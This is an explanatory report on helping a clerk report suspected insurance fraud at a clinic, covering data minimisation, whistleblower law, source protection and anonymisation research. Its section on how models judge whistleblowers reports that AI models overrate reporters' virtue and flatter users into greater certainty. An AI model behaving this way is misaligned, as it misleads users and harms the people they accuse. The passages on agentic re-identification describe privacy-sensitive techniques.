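Neither problem justifies hiding a plausible explanation. The clerk can open the report with the 31 claims, which are the strongest evidence, and state the doubts once, near the end. If the clerk fears that the doctor will see the letter, they can give the explanation without specifying which records would disprove it. A clerk who has already ruled out an explanation should say how. The recipient will probably think of the coding error anyway, and will trust a reporter who has already mentioned it.

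### How models judge whistleblowers

There is some evidence that models are too inclined to side with the whistleblower, which makes it more important to ask for the basis of each claim.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a scenario much like the clinic case. Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services never provided. Depending on the version, Bauer says nothing, tells the clinic's compliance office, tells the authorities or goes to a national newspaper. Models answered as 200 simulated people for each version, rating Bauer's motives on a six-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of two groups of real people, of 125 and 742, from earlier experiments.

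Twelve statements covered four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The table gives the models' ratings relative to the human average when Bauer reported the fraud.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five models tested earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Similar for internal reports; 0.60 to 1.36 higher for outside ones | Within 0.4, except 0.47 to 1.21 higher for the newspaper | 0.37 to 2.14 higher |
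| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.59 to 1.59 higher | 0.59 to 2.40 higher |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower | 0.56 to 1.89 lower |
| Intent to harm | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower | 0.69 to 2.35 lower |

The Claude models included Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which the researchers ran in October 2026, so the pattern isn't confined to old or small models. General kindness doesn't explain it, because when Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones.

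The researchers also examined whether Gemma's ratings hid suspicions. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to estimate from Gemma's internal activity how strongly it represented each motive, then compared these estimates with its ratings. The two matched within the margin of error for self-interest and intent to harm, so there was no sign of hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the estimates. Telling a model to be franker might therefore reduce the excess praise, but it would not reveal doubts that the model barely represents. The researchers could probe only Gemma, a fairly small open model, and the mechanism in the Claude models may differ.

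A separate test asked people and Gemma to explain, in their own words, the behaviour of an insurance company employee who discovers that colleagues have misled customers. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of the 201 people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%.

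That jump is a good reason not to let an assistant screen reporters by motive. A model that flags only users who mention a grudge will miss those who lie to hide one, and it will flag a clerk who truthfully says the clinic has just cut their hours.

The study supports only the limited warning that an assistant shouldn't treat its favourable impression of the clerk as evidence against the doctor. It doesn't show that the models were wrong about Bauer, because he is fictional and the human ratings are other people's guesses. It also doesn't measure whether models believe accusations too readily, because the scenario stipulates that the fraud happened.

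Models can also make a user more certain. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments dealt with quarrels, not fraud reports, and the models date from 2025. But in the clerk's case, too, the assistant hears only one side. A clerk who suspects fraud could become convinced of it during the conversation without any new evidence.

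### What recipients have to sort through

In NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), the median organisation wholly or partly substantiated 44% of the reports it resolved. The figure was 50% when reporters gave their names and 34% when they were anonymous. The data cover 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025 and come mostly from the records of customers who use NAVEX's hotline software.

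These figures exclude reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If 20 out of every 100 reports ended that way, a 44% rate would mean that investigators confirmed about 35 of the 100. NAVEX counts a report as unsubstantiated when an investigation finds it inaccurate, which includes the honest mistakes that the law protects. The figures don't separate these mistakes from malicious reports.

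The way people report also seems to matter. The substantiation rate was 33% for telephone hotlines, 39% for web forms and 60% for other channels, which NAVEX says are generally used in person. People may save their strongest cases for a manager they trust. Managers also probably ask questions that turn a suspicion into a checkable claim, and a good assistant could do the same before the clerk fills in the web form.

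The number of reports is rising. NAVEX's median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees, and the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. Orrick InfoBytes (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in the year to September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before.

A few people can account for a large part of such totals. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips, of which two individuals sent about 12,000, or some 16 a day each. The same two had sent more than 14,000 of roughly 25,000 tips the year before. Without them, the number of tips rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000, while the full total grew by only 8%. Including their tips therefore makes the problem look larger in either year but obscures how quickly everyone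 else's reports increased.

The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it barred five that year. The threat of a bar does little to stop someone who sends thousands of tips without claiming a reward. Rewards are rare in any case. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the SEC made 48 individual awards in 2025 and 65 in the year to September 2026.

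None of these counts shows how much AI has contributed. The SEC does not say how its two serial filers wrote their tips, and NAVEX lists economic uncertainty and more complex cases among the possible reasons investigations have slowed. The best evidence of a flood still comes from people who handle complaints, such as the S-RM consultants who described a wave of spurious reports written by chatbots.

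Better data exist for consumer complaints. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was written with AI help. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. Shin and Kim analysed more than 820,000 complaints to the same agency and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to win relief from the company. Their follow-up experiments supported the view that AI had made the complaints more persuasive.

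Help with writing from an AI assistant benefits people who have a sound case but write badly, because a recipient might otherwise put their letter aside as hard to follow. But it can also make a complaint more persuasive without making it more accurate, even when the complaint is unfounded. Recipients also can no longer treat a well-organised letter as a rough sign that its author took much trouble over it.

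The benefits of helping people draft reports outweigh the harms, provided the assistant keeps the reports short and specific. Refusing to help would mainly stop people who write poorly from reporting, since people determined to send thousands of tips have shown they will do so anyway.

Automatic submission needs tighter limits than drafting. In an afternoon, anyone with an assistant that can fill in web forms could submit as many reports as the SEC's two serial filers. The assistant's developer can reasonably require users to approve each report before it is sent, and prevent the assistant from resending an accusation that contains nothing new.

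## How much personal information a report needs

A short, specific report about the doctor still has to name the doctor. If the clerk writes only that "a member of staff" may have billed for visits that never happened, the fraud office has nobody to look up. The report doesn't need the patients' names, because the insurer already has them and they add nothing to the allegation.

Minimisation means including only the personal information that the recipient needs to act. The EU's general data protection law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a purpose. A report with too little information also fails this standard because it is not adequate, a requirement people tend to forget.

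Reporters find this standard hard to apply because they don't know what an investigation requires. The clinic's insurance billing form lists the facts to include, but the clerk has no such form for reporting fraud and has probably never worked on a fraud case. The clerk may also fear getting only one chance, since the clinic could close their account that afternoon if it becomes suspicious. Both problems make it tempting to send the whole file.

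Sending the information in stages is usually better. The first report should give the recipient enough to open a case and find the records, and it should mention what else the clerk has. The recipient can then ask for whatever is missing. This works badly for someone who reports anonymously and leaves no way to reply, so that person should put every doubtful claim number in the first report.

### What the EU Directive requires

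Most of the EU whistleblower Directive's rules on personal information apply to the recipient of a report. Article 17 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024) forbids recipients to collect personal data that are "manifestly not relevant" to a report, and requires them to delete any collected by accident. If the clerk sends 400 diagnoses, the recipient should therefore delete those that are plainly irrelevant to the billing. But an investigator can keep any whose relevance is unclear, and someone will have opened the file before anything is deleted.

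Article 21 gives reporters immunity for breaking confidentiality only for information they reasonably believed was necessary to reveal the breach. Ordinary law still applies to anything else they disclose. The clerk could therefore be safe in sending a list of claims but liable for including the column of diagnoses beside it. The article also protects reporters from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

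Under Article 16, only authorised staff may learn who the reporter is, unless the reporter agrees or the law requires disclosure, for instance so that the accused person can mount a defence. Authorities may use trade secrets in a report only to follow up on that report.

Article 22 gives the person reported the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see their file. Authorities must also protect that person's identity during the investigation. The right to see the file is a further reason to be careful about naming bystanders. If the clerk writes that a named colleague said Dr A was abroad in May, the doctor may eventually read it, and the colleague never agreed to be a witness. The clerk can instead write "a colleague in reception" and give the name if an investigator asks.

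### When employees copy documents

US courts have mostly considered how much information an employee may take in cases where an employer fired someone for taking too much. They usually apply tests from two discrimination cases.

Niswander, a claims adjuster at Cincinnati Insurance, had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She had none about pay, so she sent them files that would remind her of occasions when she thought the company had retaliated against her. Some contained confidential information about policyholders. The company fired her, and in 2008 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that anti-discrimination law did not protect what she had done. Hapner Law's *Sixth Circuit Finds Production of Irrelevant Confidential Documents During Discovery* (2008) sets out the court's six factors:

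| Factor | Niswander's case | The clerk's safest course |
|---|---|---|
| How the employee got the documents | Through her job, but she searched her files for evidence | Use entries that came up in ordinary billing work |
| Who received them | Her lawyers | Show them only to a lawyer or an investigator |
| What they contained | Policyholders' details, and no proof of retaliation | Leave out whatever doesn't bear on the billing |
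| Why she handed them over | To jog her memory | Be able to say what each item shows |
| The employer's privacy policy | She broke it | Read the policy first |
| Other ways to preserve the evidence | She could have written notes | List the claim numbers instead of copying the file |

The court thought that only the first two factors arguably helped Niswander, and neither helped much. It was trying to avoid protecting employees so much that it encouraged them to stockpile confidential files in case of a future dispute, or so little that it gave employers an excuse to fire people who complain.

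Quinlan, a human resources officer at Curtiss-Wright, believed the company had passed her over for promotion because she was a woman. She copied more than 1,800 pages and gave them to her lawyer. According to Littler (2010), a law firm that represents employers, many of the pages contained colleagues' personal information, including Social Security numbers and salaries.

The New Jersey Supreme Court used seven factors in her case. The highest court in Massachusetts adopted them in *Verdrager v. Mintz, Levin* (2016) and explained each one. Five largely match the Sixth Circuit's: how the employee got the document, what she did with it, how confidential it was, whether she broke a clear policy, and why she copied it instead of describing it to her lawyer. When judges consider whether she broke a policy, they also ask whether the employer routinely enforced it. For the sixth factor, they weigh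 the document's relevance against any disruption to the employer's business. The seventh, the purpose of anti-discrimination law, matters only in close cases.

Quinlan won, but Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim* explains that the law did not protect her copying of the 1,800 pages. It did protect her lawyers' use of one document, her boss's performance appraisal, when they questioned a witness. Littler's *Quinlan Revisited* describes the case as protecting the theft of personnel records, and an assistant that relied on that summary would give dangerous advice.

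An employee who takes confidential documents can also face prosecution. Ivonne Saavedra took hundreds of confidential documents from her employer, a New Jersey school board, to support an employment lawsuit. JD Supra (2015) reports that the state's Supreme Court refused to recognise a privilege that would have protected her from criminal charges.

#### Fraud cases

Courts have been more forgiving when the documents show fraud against the government. Matthew Cieszynski accused his former employer, LifeWatch, of making false Medicare claims for heart monitoring. He had given his lawyer and the government a spreadsheet with health information on 52,000 patients, some of whom had no government insurance and no connection with the case. LifeWatch sued him for breach of confidence. According to the National Law Review's *When Relators Steal Corporate Documents*, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed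 that claim in 2016. Cieszynski had shown the material to no one else, and the judge thought that punishing someone for taking slightly too much would "gut the strength and purpose" of whistleblower protection.

But in *Shmushkovich et al v. Home Bound Healthcare, Inc. et al* (2015), another Illinois judge noted that courts have protected only the collection of material reasonably related to the case. The opinion cites an appeals court that let a company pursue its claim against a whistleblower whose copying was "overbroad and unreasonable". In the Home Bound case, a former employee had kept an encrypted copy of all his work files, which his lawyer stored in a sealed envelope. The judge let him keep the relevant files but ordered him to destroy the rest and give the company a list of what he had kept.

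Employers still raise the issue. *Insurer Says Whistleblower Stole Docs In Medicare FCA Case* (Villani, December 2025) reported that an insurer accused of paying kickbacks wanted to question the whistleblower about unauthorised photographs of its files.

The clerk can't safely assume that a judge will be as lenient as the one in the LifeWatch case. A handwritten list of doubtful claim numbers and their dates would be safer for the clerk and better for the patients' privacy, because it would identify the claims to investigate without copying any diagnoses. If a lawyer later says a lawsuit needs the original records, the lawyer can also advise how to get them.

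### How journalists decide whom to name

A fraud office can keep the doctor's name confidential, but a journalist may publish it, so journalists have developed their own norms on naming people.

The code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists in the US includes a duty to minimise harm. Under the code, journalists should weigh the public's need for information against the harm of publishing it, and a legal right to obtain information is not an ethical reason to publish it. The code gives private people more control over information about themselves than it gives people who seek power or attention. Journalists should also consider the consequences of identifying a suspect before any charge.

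The Editors' Code, which binds most national newspapers in Britain, allows some intrusions into privacy if they serve the public interest, for example by exposing crime or protecting public health. Editors must show they reasonably believed that publication would serve that interest and be proportionate to it. Under the code, newspapers should not generally identify the relatives or friends of an accused person unless they are genuinely relevant to the story.

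A story about the clinic could pass such a test without naming any patients. Whether it should name the doctor is less clear. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that someone under criminal investigation generally has a reasonable expectation of privacy about the investigation until they are charged. A British newspaper might therefore report that investigators are examining a clinic's claims but leave out the doctor's name for months.

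Journalists also need to verify an accusation and give the accused a chance to answer it, so the clerk has to tell the journalist who the doctor is, even if the newspaper never prints the name. The doctor's reply might reveal the coding error before publication. But contacting the doctor might also give them time to tamper with records, the danger Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues identified, so the clerk should ask when the journalist plans to do it.

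Withholding the patients' names makes the journalist's job harder, because the most direct check is to ask patients whether they attended. The clerk still shouldn't hand over the names. An insurer can contact the same patients without telling any outsider that they visited the clinic, which is a good reason to try the insurer first.

### The Panama Papers and the US cables

Two large leaks show how much these choices matter. In 2015 an anonymous source began sending the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The newspaper shared the files, which eventually numbered 11.5 million, with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). More than 370 reporters spent about a year checking them before the first stories appeared in April 2016.

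ICIJ never published the full archive. In May 2016 it released a searchable database of about 214,000 offshore entities and the people connected with them, but held back emails, bank records, passports and telephone numbers. WikiLeaks criticised ICIJ for withholding so much. According to ICIJ, governments had still recovered more than $1.3 billion in taxes and penalties by 2021 as a result of the leak. But the database still exposed people who had done nothing wrong. Offshore companies have lawful uses, and ICIJ relied on a notice saying so to protect the reputations of everyone it listed.

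WikiLeaks began more cautiously with its own archive of 251,287 US diplomatic cables. From November 2010 it worked with newspapers that removed the names of people who might be in danger. Then a book by two *Guardian* journalists printed the passphrase to an encrypted file of the whole archive, copies of which were already circulating online. By the end of August 2011, outsiders had matched the passphrase to the file. On 2 September WikiLeaks published the whole archive without redactions. It argued that governments could already read the cables, so the people named in them needed to know. Its former newspaper partners condemned the decision.

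Some of the harm is well documented. Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian journalist, fled Ethiopia that month after officials questioned him about a cable that named him and mentioned his source in the government. Months before the full release, the US State Department had warned hundreds of people mentioned in the cables and moved a few of them. Nobody has shown that the cables led to a death. In 2020, lawyers for the US government told a London court that some sources named in WikiLeaks material had later disappeared, but the lawyers said they could not prove the publication was the cause. When WikiLeaks's founder, Julian Assange, pleaded guilty in 2024, the judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim.

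This evidence does not support the worst predictions about the cables, but having to flee one's country is a serious harm. It would also be hard to trace a killing or an arrest to one document among 251,287. The two leaks are not a controlled comparison, because the files were so different and because ICIJ kept control of its archive while WikiLeaks lost control of its own. The clerk faces a similar risk, since masking names in one copy protects the patients only as long as the complete copy stays secure.

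### The spreadsheet, column by column

The clerk should remove the rows for irrelevant claims before removing any columns. Only 31 of the 400 claims fall on days when Dr A was on leave, so the clerk can leave out the other 369. The clerk can mention having looked at 400 claims, so the recipient knows how common the problem was.

The table shows what to do with the remaining 31 rows. "Hold" means leaving the information out until the recipient asks for it and explains why they need it.

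| Column | Clinic's hotline | Public insurer's fraud office | Clerk's own lawyer | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient name | Hold | Hold | Mask as "Patient 1", "Patient 2" | Hold, and give only if the patient agrees |
| Diagnosis | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold, and give only if the patient agrees |
| Date | Keep | Keep | Keep | Mask by giving only the months |
| Doctor | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, for checking |
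| Amount | Keep | Keep | Keep | Mask by giving only the total |
| Claim number | Keep | Keep | Hold until the lawyer takes the case | Hold |

Anyone with access to the clinic's or the insurer's records can use the claim number to find the patient, the diagnosis and the payment, but a stranger can't learn any of these from the number alone. The version for the fraud office has 31 rows and four columns, or 124 cells. The original has 2,400 cells, so the clerk can make a complete allegation with about 5% of the file.

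A lawyer can assess the pattern without knowing who the patients are. US health-privacy rules would let the clerk share the records with a lawyer they have hired, but that alone isn't a reason to share them at the first meeting. The lawyer does need the doctor's name, partly to check that the firm doesn't already represent the doctor.

The journalist gets less because dates and amounts can identify patients even without names. A neighbour who drove someone to the clinic on 4 April, or a relative who has seen the bill, could recognise the entry. The sentence "Between March and June, 31 claims fell on days when the doctor was on leave" is enough to give the journalist the point of the story. If the clerk insists on posting publicly, the post should contain no patient information, and leaving out the doctor's name would remove most of the risk to someone who may be innocent.

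The table would be different if the doctor were suspected of billing for treating illnesses that patients didn't have. The diagnoses would then be the evidence, and the fraud office would need them for the claims in question. A medical regulator may not have the insurer's claims, so it might need more than a list of claim numbers once it opened a case.

Limiting the personal information in a report also protects the doctor. The clerk must report that the calendar showed Dr A on leave, but if the entry reads "sick leave, surgery", the clerk should leave out the surgery.

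An assistant can give all this advice from the column headings alone. Before uploading any patient records, the clerk can type in the six headings, describe the suspicion and learn what to remove.

### When redaction destroys evidence

An assistant that treats every name as a hazard will make the opposite mistake and remove too much. It might turn "Dr A billed for 31 visits while on leave" into "a clinician billed for several visits during a period of absence". Nobody could investigate a claim that vague, and the clerk might not notice that the details were missing.

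Blacking out names can also hide a pattern, such as the same patient appearing in two claims for the same hour. Replacing the name with "Patient 7" in both rows keeps the overlap visible. The clerk should store the list that matches labels to names separately and securely.

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that replaces sensitive passages with broader terms that are still true, instead of deleting them. The system asks a language model for possible replacements, ranks them by how vague they are, and has the model try to guess the original from each replacement and the surrounding text. It then chooses the most informative replacement for which the model fails to guess the original. On a standard set of test documents, this preserved more useful content than blacking out the same passages, and it raised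 the risk of identifying someone by less than one percentage point. The system does not find sensitive passages itself, so someone must mark them first.

When a report of wrongdoing replaces personal details, the replacements should be true. Pilán and colleagues warn against misleading replacements, such as changing "broken arm" to "bird flu". Some privacy tools insert realistic false names, which is harmless in a test database. In a fraud report, an invented name could lead an investigator to pursue a real person who has that name. A vague but true description, such as "an outpatient" or "a patient in their forties", is safer.

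The clerk should never edit the original file. If the clinic's copy later changes or disappears, an untouched original may be the best evidence of what it once contained. If the clerk has edited it, the doctor's lawyer will ask what else the clerk altered. The EU Directive has a similar rule for authorities. When a report reaches the wrong member of staff, that person must forward it "without modification". Deleting files to protect patients can also look like destroying evidence. In the Home Bound case, the employee destroyed irrelevant documents, but a judge had ordered it, and the company received a list of the ones he kept.

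The clerk should therefore mask the information in a new document, and has to remove it completely, because hiding a spreadsheet column leaves its contents in the file. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland published details of 9,483 officers and staff when it answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that had a hidden worksheet. Copying the 31 rows and four columns into a blank file is safer than deleting data from the original. The clerk should then compare every figure with the source, because a model can change a number when it reformats a table.

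The new file should include a note of what was left out. With a line such as "I have left out patients' names and diagnoses; the original is unaltered", investigators know they can ask for more, and nobody mistakes the extract for the complete record.

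## Protecting the person who reports

Leaving out the patients' names doesn't hide the clerk's identity. When the fraud office asks the clinic about 31 claims that fell on a doctor's days off, the clinic will want to know who could see both the claims and the calendar. If three people do the billing, the clerk will be one of three suspects.

Anti-retaliation law helps the clerk only after the clinic has learned who made the report. Whether the clinic learns this depends on how well the recipient protects the clerk's identity, what the report reveals about its author, and who can read the clerk's conversation with the assistant.

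### When journalists can refuse to name a source

In 1989 someone phoned William Goodwin, a trainee at the British magazine *The Engineer*, and told him that a company called Tetra had financial problems. The information seemed to come from a confidential plan that had gone missing. English courts ordered Goodwin to hand over notes that would identify the caller and fined him £5,000 when he refused. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the order violated his freedom of expression. A state needs an "overriding requirement in the public interest" to force a journalist to reveal a source. Tetra already had an injunction against publication, and the court found that the company's wish to identify a disloyal employee did not justify the order.

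Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act turns this principle into detailed EU rules, which have applied since August 2025. Member states may not make journalists reveal their sources, or search or spy on journalists to identify those sources, unless national law allows it and an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case. A judge or another independent authority must also approve, normally in advance.

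American journalists have less protection. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from answering a grand jury's questions about their sources. Justice Powell, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote that judges should weigh each case on its facts, and many lower courts have since recognised a limited privilege. Nearly all states also protect sources in their own courts. But Congress has never passed a federal shield law, so protection in federal investigations depends heavily on Justice Department policy, which each administration can change (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

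In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded a 2022 rule that had generally barred prosecutors from using subpoenas and similar orders to obtain journalists' newsgathering records, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Changes Policy To Authorize Compulsory Process For Reporters’ Records* (2025). Under the current rule, the eCFR's *Policy regarding obtaining information*, the Attorney General must approve most such demands. The information should be essential to the case, and prosecutors should first try to get it in other ways. In leak investigations, the Attorney General can also authorise a subpoena if the head of the affected agency certifies that the material was properly classified and the harm significant.

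The government should normally warn a journalist before it obtains their phone or email records from a provider, but it can delay the warning until 90 days after it receives the records. By then it may have identified the journalist's source. The rule gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Prosecutors have used these powers repeatedly in 2026. In January the FBI searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home and seized her devices, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026). The department also subpoenaed reporters at the *Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, then withdrew the subpoenas in June. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* records a February demand for Matthew Cole's notes and testimony about a confidential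 source. *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications* (Deese, 2026) reports that in July the department said it would withdraw subpoenas for *New York Times* reporters' call and text records. News organisations can evidently get the government to withdraw subpoenas, but a withdrawal does not reverse a search that has already taken place.

A billing clerk is unlikely to attract a national security investigation, and a private lawsuit is the more realistic threat. For example, the scientist Yanping Chen is suing the FBI for mishandling information about her, and wants the journalist Catherine Herridge to say who told her about an FBI investigation into Chen. Stern (2026) explains in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that a judge fined Herridge $800 a day for refusing, then suspended the fines in August while she asked the Supreme Court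 to hear her case. The Court could decide whether to take the case as soon as this month.

Stern, who works for a press-freedom group, argues that nobody should sacrifice source confidentiality for one person's compensation, which in Chen's case could be as little as $1,000. The argument is strong for the press as a whole but less comforting for Chen, because prosecutors never charged her, and without the source's name she may be unable to prove who wronged her. Source protection also shields people who expose the innocent, which is another reason for the clerk to be accurate.

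If the clerk chooses a journalist, they should first ask who else at the newspaper will know the clerk's name and what the journalist will do if a court demands it.

### What the Reality Winner documents gave away

A journalist can expose a source by accident, even one they would go to prison to protect. The Perugia Principles, which Julie Posetti, Suelette Dreyfus and Naomi Colvin published in 2019, are 12 guidelines for journalists who work with whistleblowers. They tell journalists to protect the source first, offer a safe way to make first contact, and explain the risks of digital exposure. They also encourage journalists to publish original documents when it is safe, so that readers can check the story, but it is hard to know when it is safe.

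In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She mailed it to *The Intercept*, a news website, whose reporters gave the government a copy to check that it was genuine. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency's logs showed that six people had printed it, and an audit of their computers found that one of them, Winner, had emailed *The Intercept*, apparently about a podcast. The FBI arrested her two days before the story came out. A judge later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

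The copy that *The Intercept* put online also had a pattern of faint yellow dots, which many colour printers add to every page. Outside experts decoded the dots into a printer's serial number and the time of printing. The dots are the most famous part of the case, but the FBI did not mention them in its court filing. It relied on the creases, the print log and the email, so removing the dots would not have saved her.

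A clerk who types out the 31 claim numbers avoids the creases and the dots, but opening or exporting the spreadsheet may still leave a record in the clinic's system, even if the clerk never sends the file to anyone.

### How a report identifies its author

The six people who had printed the report formed what privacy researchers call an *anonymity set*, the group of people who could be the source as far as the investigator can tell. The email cut the set to one. A report that doesn't name its author can also cut the set to one through its contents.

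*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) uses the example of an invented employee, Jane Doe, who sees her manager pour a toxic substance into a sink. Five people work in her group. If she writes that it happened "after our group meeting", the company can tell that one of the five wrote the report, and if only she stayed behind, it can identify her. A version that names the manager, the substance and the room but omits the meeting can be safer for her, even though it contains more names. A version that says only that somebody poured a liquid somewhere would protect her best, but it would be too vague to investigate.

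Even that last version contains clues. Her colleagues might recognise the misspelling of "receptacle", and the time coming before the place suggests a native speaker of German or Dutch. Someone with enough of her emails could compare other habits, such as punctuation and sentence length.

An anonymity set also needs to be large enough to deter punishment. As Staufer and colleagues note, a company that cannot tell which of five people reported it could dismiss the whole department.

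A report should explain how its author knows each fact, but doing so can increase these risks. "I noticed this while covering for a colleague in May" is good evidence, but it comes close to identifying the clerk. The clerk can instead write "the clinic's billing records and calendar show 31 claims on days when Dr A was on leave", so that the fraud office knows where the facts came from but not who found them. The clerk can give the personal account once an investigator has explained who will see it.

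An assistant should also ask whether the clerk has already raised the matter at work. If the clerk told a manager in April that the claims looked odd, careful wording in a June report will do little to hide who sent it, because the clinic already knows whom to suspect.

A file itself can help identify the person who reports. A word-processor document usually stores its author's name and when it was edited, and a photograph may store where it was taken. Pasting the text into a new document doesn't necessarily solve this, because the new file may store the same name. The clerk should check the file's properties, or type the report into a web form.

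### Software that disguises a report

Staufer and colleagues built a tool for this problem in 2024. It rates each word by how much it might reveal. Names start as high risk, and misspelt or surprising words as medium risk. The whistleblower can change these ratings, because the software lacks their knowledge of the workplace. The tool then replaces medium-risk nouns with broader ones, such as "vehicle" for "car", and removes or blanks out high-risk words. Finally, a small language model rewrites the damaged text in a neutral style.

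A test of whether rewriting hid an author's style used film reviews by 62 people. Attribution software named the right author for 98.81% of the original reviews and 31.22% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting made the authors much harder to identify, but random guessing would be right only 1.6% of the time.

The paper's summary pairs the 31.22% with the claim that the tool preserved up to 73.1% of the meaning, but the 31.22% comes from the larger model at its most random setting and the 73.1% from the smaller model at its most cautious setting. The 73.1% is also a similarity score, not the share of facts that survived.

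In a second test, on 127 European court cases, the tool removed 93% of indirect clues but only 53% of direct identifiers such as case numbers and names, partly because the language model put names back with slightly different spellings. It also invented dates in 20.5% of the rewritten cases and people in 4.7%. Either error could ruin a good fraud report. The researchers had not yet tested the tool with whistleblowers and said a person must edit its output.

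Models have improved a great deal since then, but people and programs have also become better at identifying authors. Deleting obvious identifiers was already a weak defence. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal data failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. In *Beyond PII* (2025), people who tried to rewrite short texts so that a model could no longer infer a personal attribute succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time.

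#### Agents that search the web

AI agents can now take small clues from a text and search the web for a person who fits them. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested defences against this on interviews that Anthropic had published about how professionals use AI. They started with 1,250 transcripts and kept the 53 in which an agent had identified the speaker, or a small group that included them. They then disguised these transcripts in various ways and had three models with web search try to identify the speakers.

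Their own method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to look for details that could identify the speaker. Another model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. AURA compares the result with the original to see which passages had to change, generates several replacements for just those passages, and picks the version that reveals the least about the speaker.

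| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting names, dates and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| An earlier method with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, checking eight fixed attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, searching for risky details | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
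| Heavy random word replacement | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges for speakers cover the three attacking models. For AURA, they also cover the different models that did the rewriting. "Useful detail" means facts linking the speaker's background to what they said.

A user who asks an assistant to "make this anonymous" gets a result like those in the second or third row. The detailed instructions did worse, probably because they also told the model what to preserve. So an assistant should never tell the clerk that a rewritten report is anonymous, but it can say which clues it removed and which remain.

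AURA's first step is awkward for a whistleblower because the model that looks for risky details has to read the original text and search the web for its contents. A researcher preparing interviews for release can accept that, but a whistleblower would be sharing the secret before it was protected. The version with eight fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, does not need the search. With open models that can run on the user's own computer, that version left between 3 and 12 speakers identifiable.

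Unlike the attacker in the test, the clinic doesn't need the web to identify the clerk, because it has the staff rota, the access logs and years of the clerk's emails. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) found that rewriting text with a language model hides its author less well as an attacker links more of the author's texts. So a clerk who sends five more messages after a report gives away more than the report alone would. Keeping follow-ups short and factual limits how much they reveal.

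### When an inspection points to the reporter

Suppose the clerk sends a report that contains nothing to identify who wrote it, and inspectors arrive at the clinic a week later. The clinic never sees the report, but it can guess from the inspection that someone sent one.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that inspectors choose their targets partly at random, so that the clinic cannot tell whether a report prompted the visit. They borrow a definition from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output reveals about any single input. Compare two worlds that are identical except that in one of them the clerk filed a report. For any set *A* of possible sequences of inspections, the method must satisfy

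Pr(*A* if the clerk reported) ≤ Pr(*A* if the clerk did not) + δ

where δ is a small number that the inspectors choose. If the clinic starts with a probability π that the clerk reported, watching the inspections can improve its chance of guessing correctly by at most δ times the smaller of π and 1 − π. With δ = 0.1 and π = 50%, its chance of being right rises from 50% to 55% at most.

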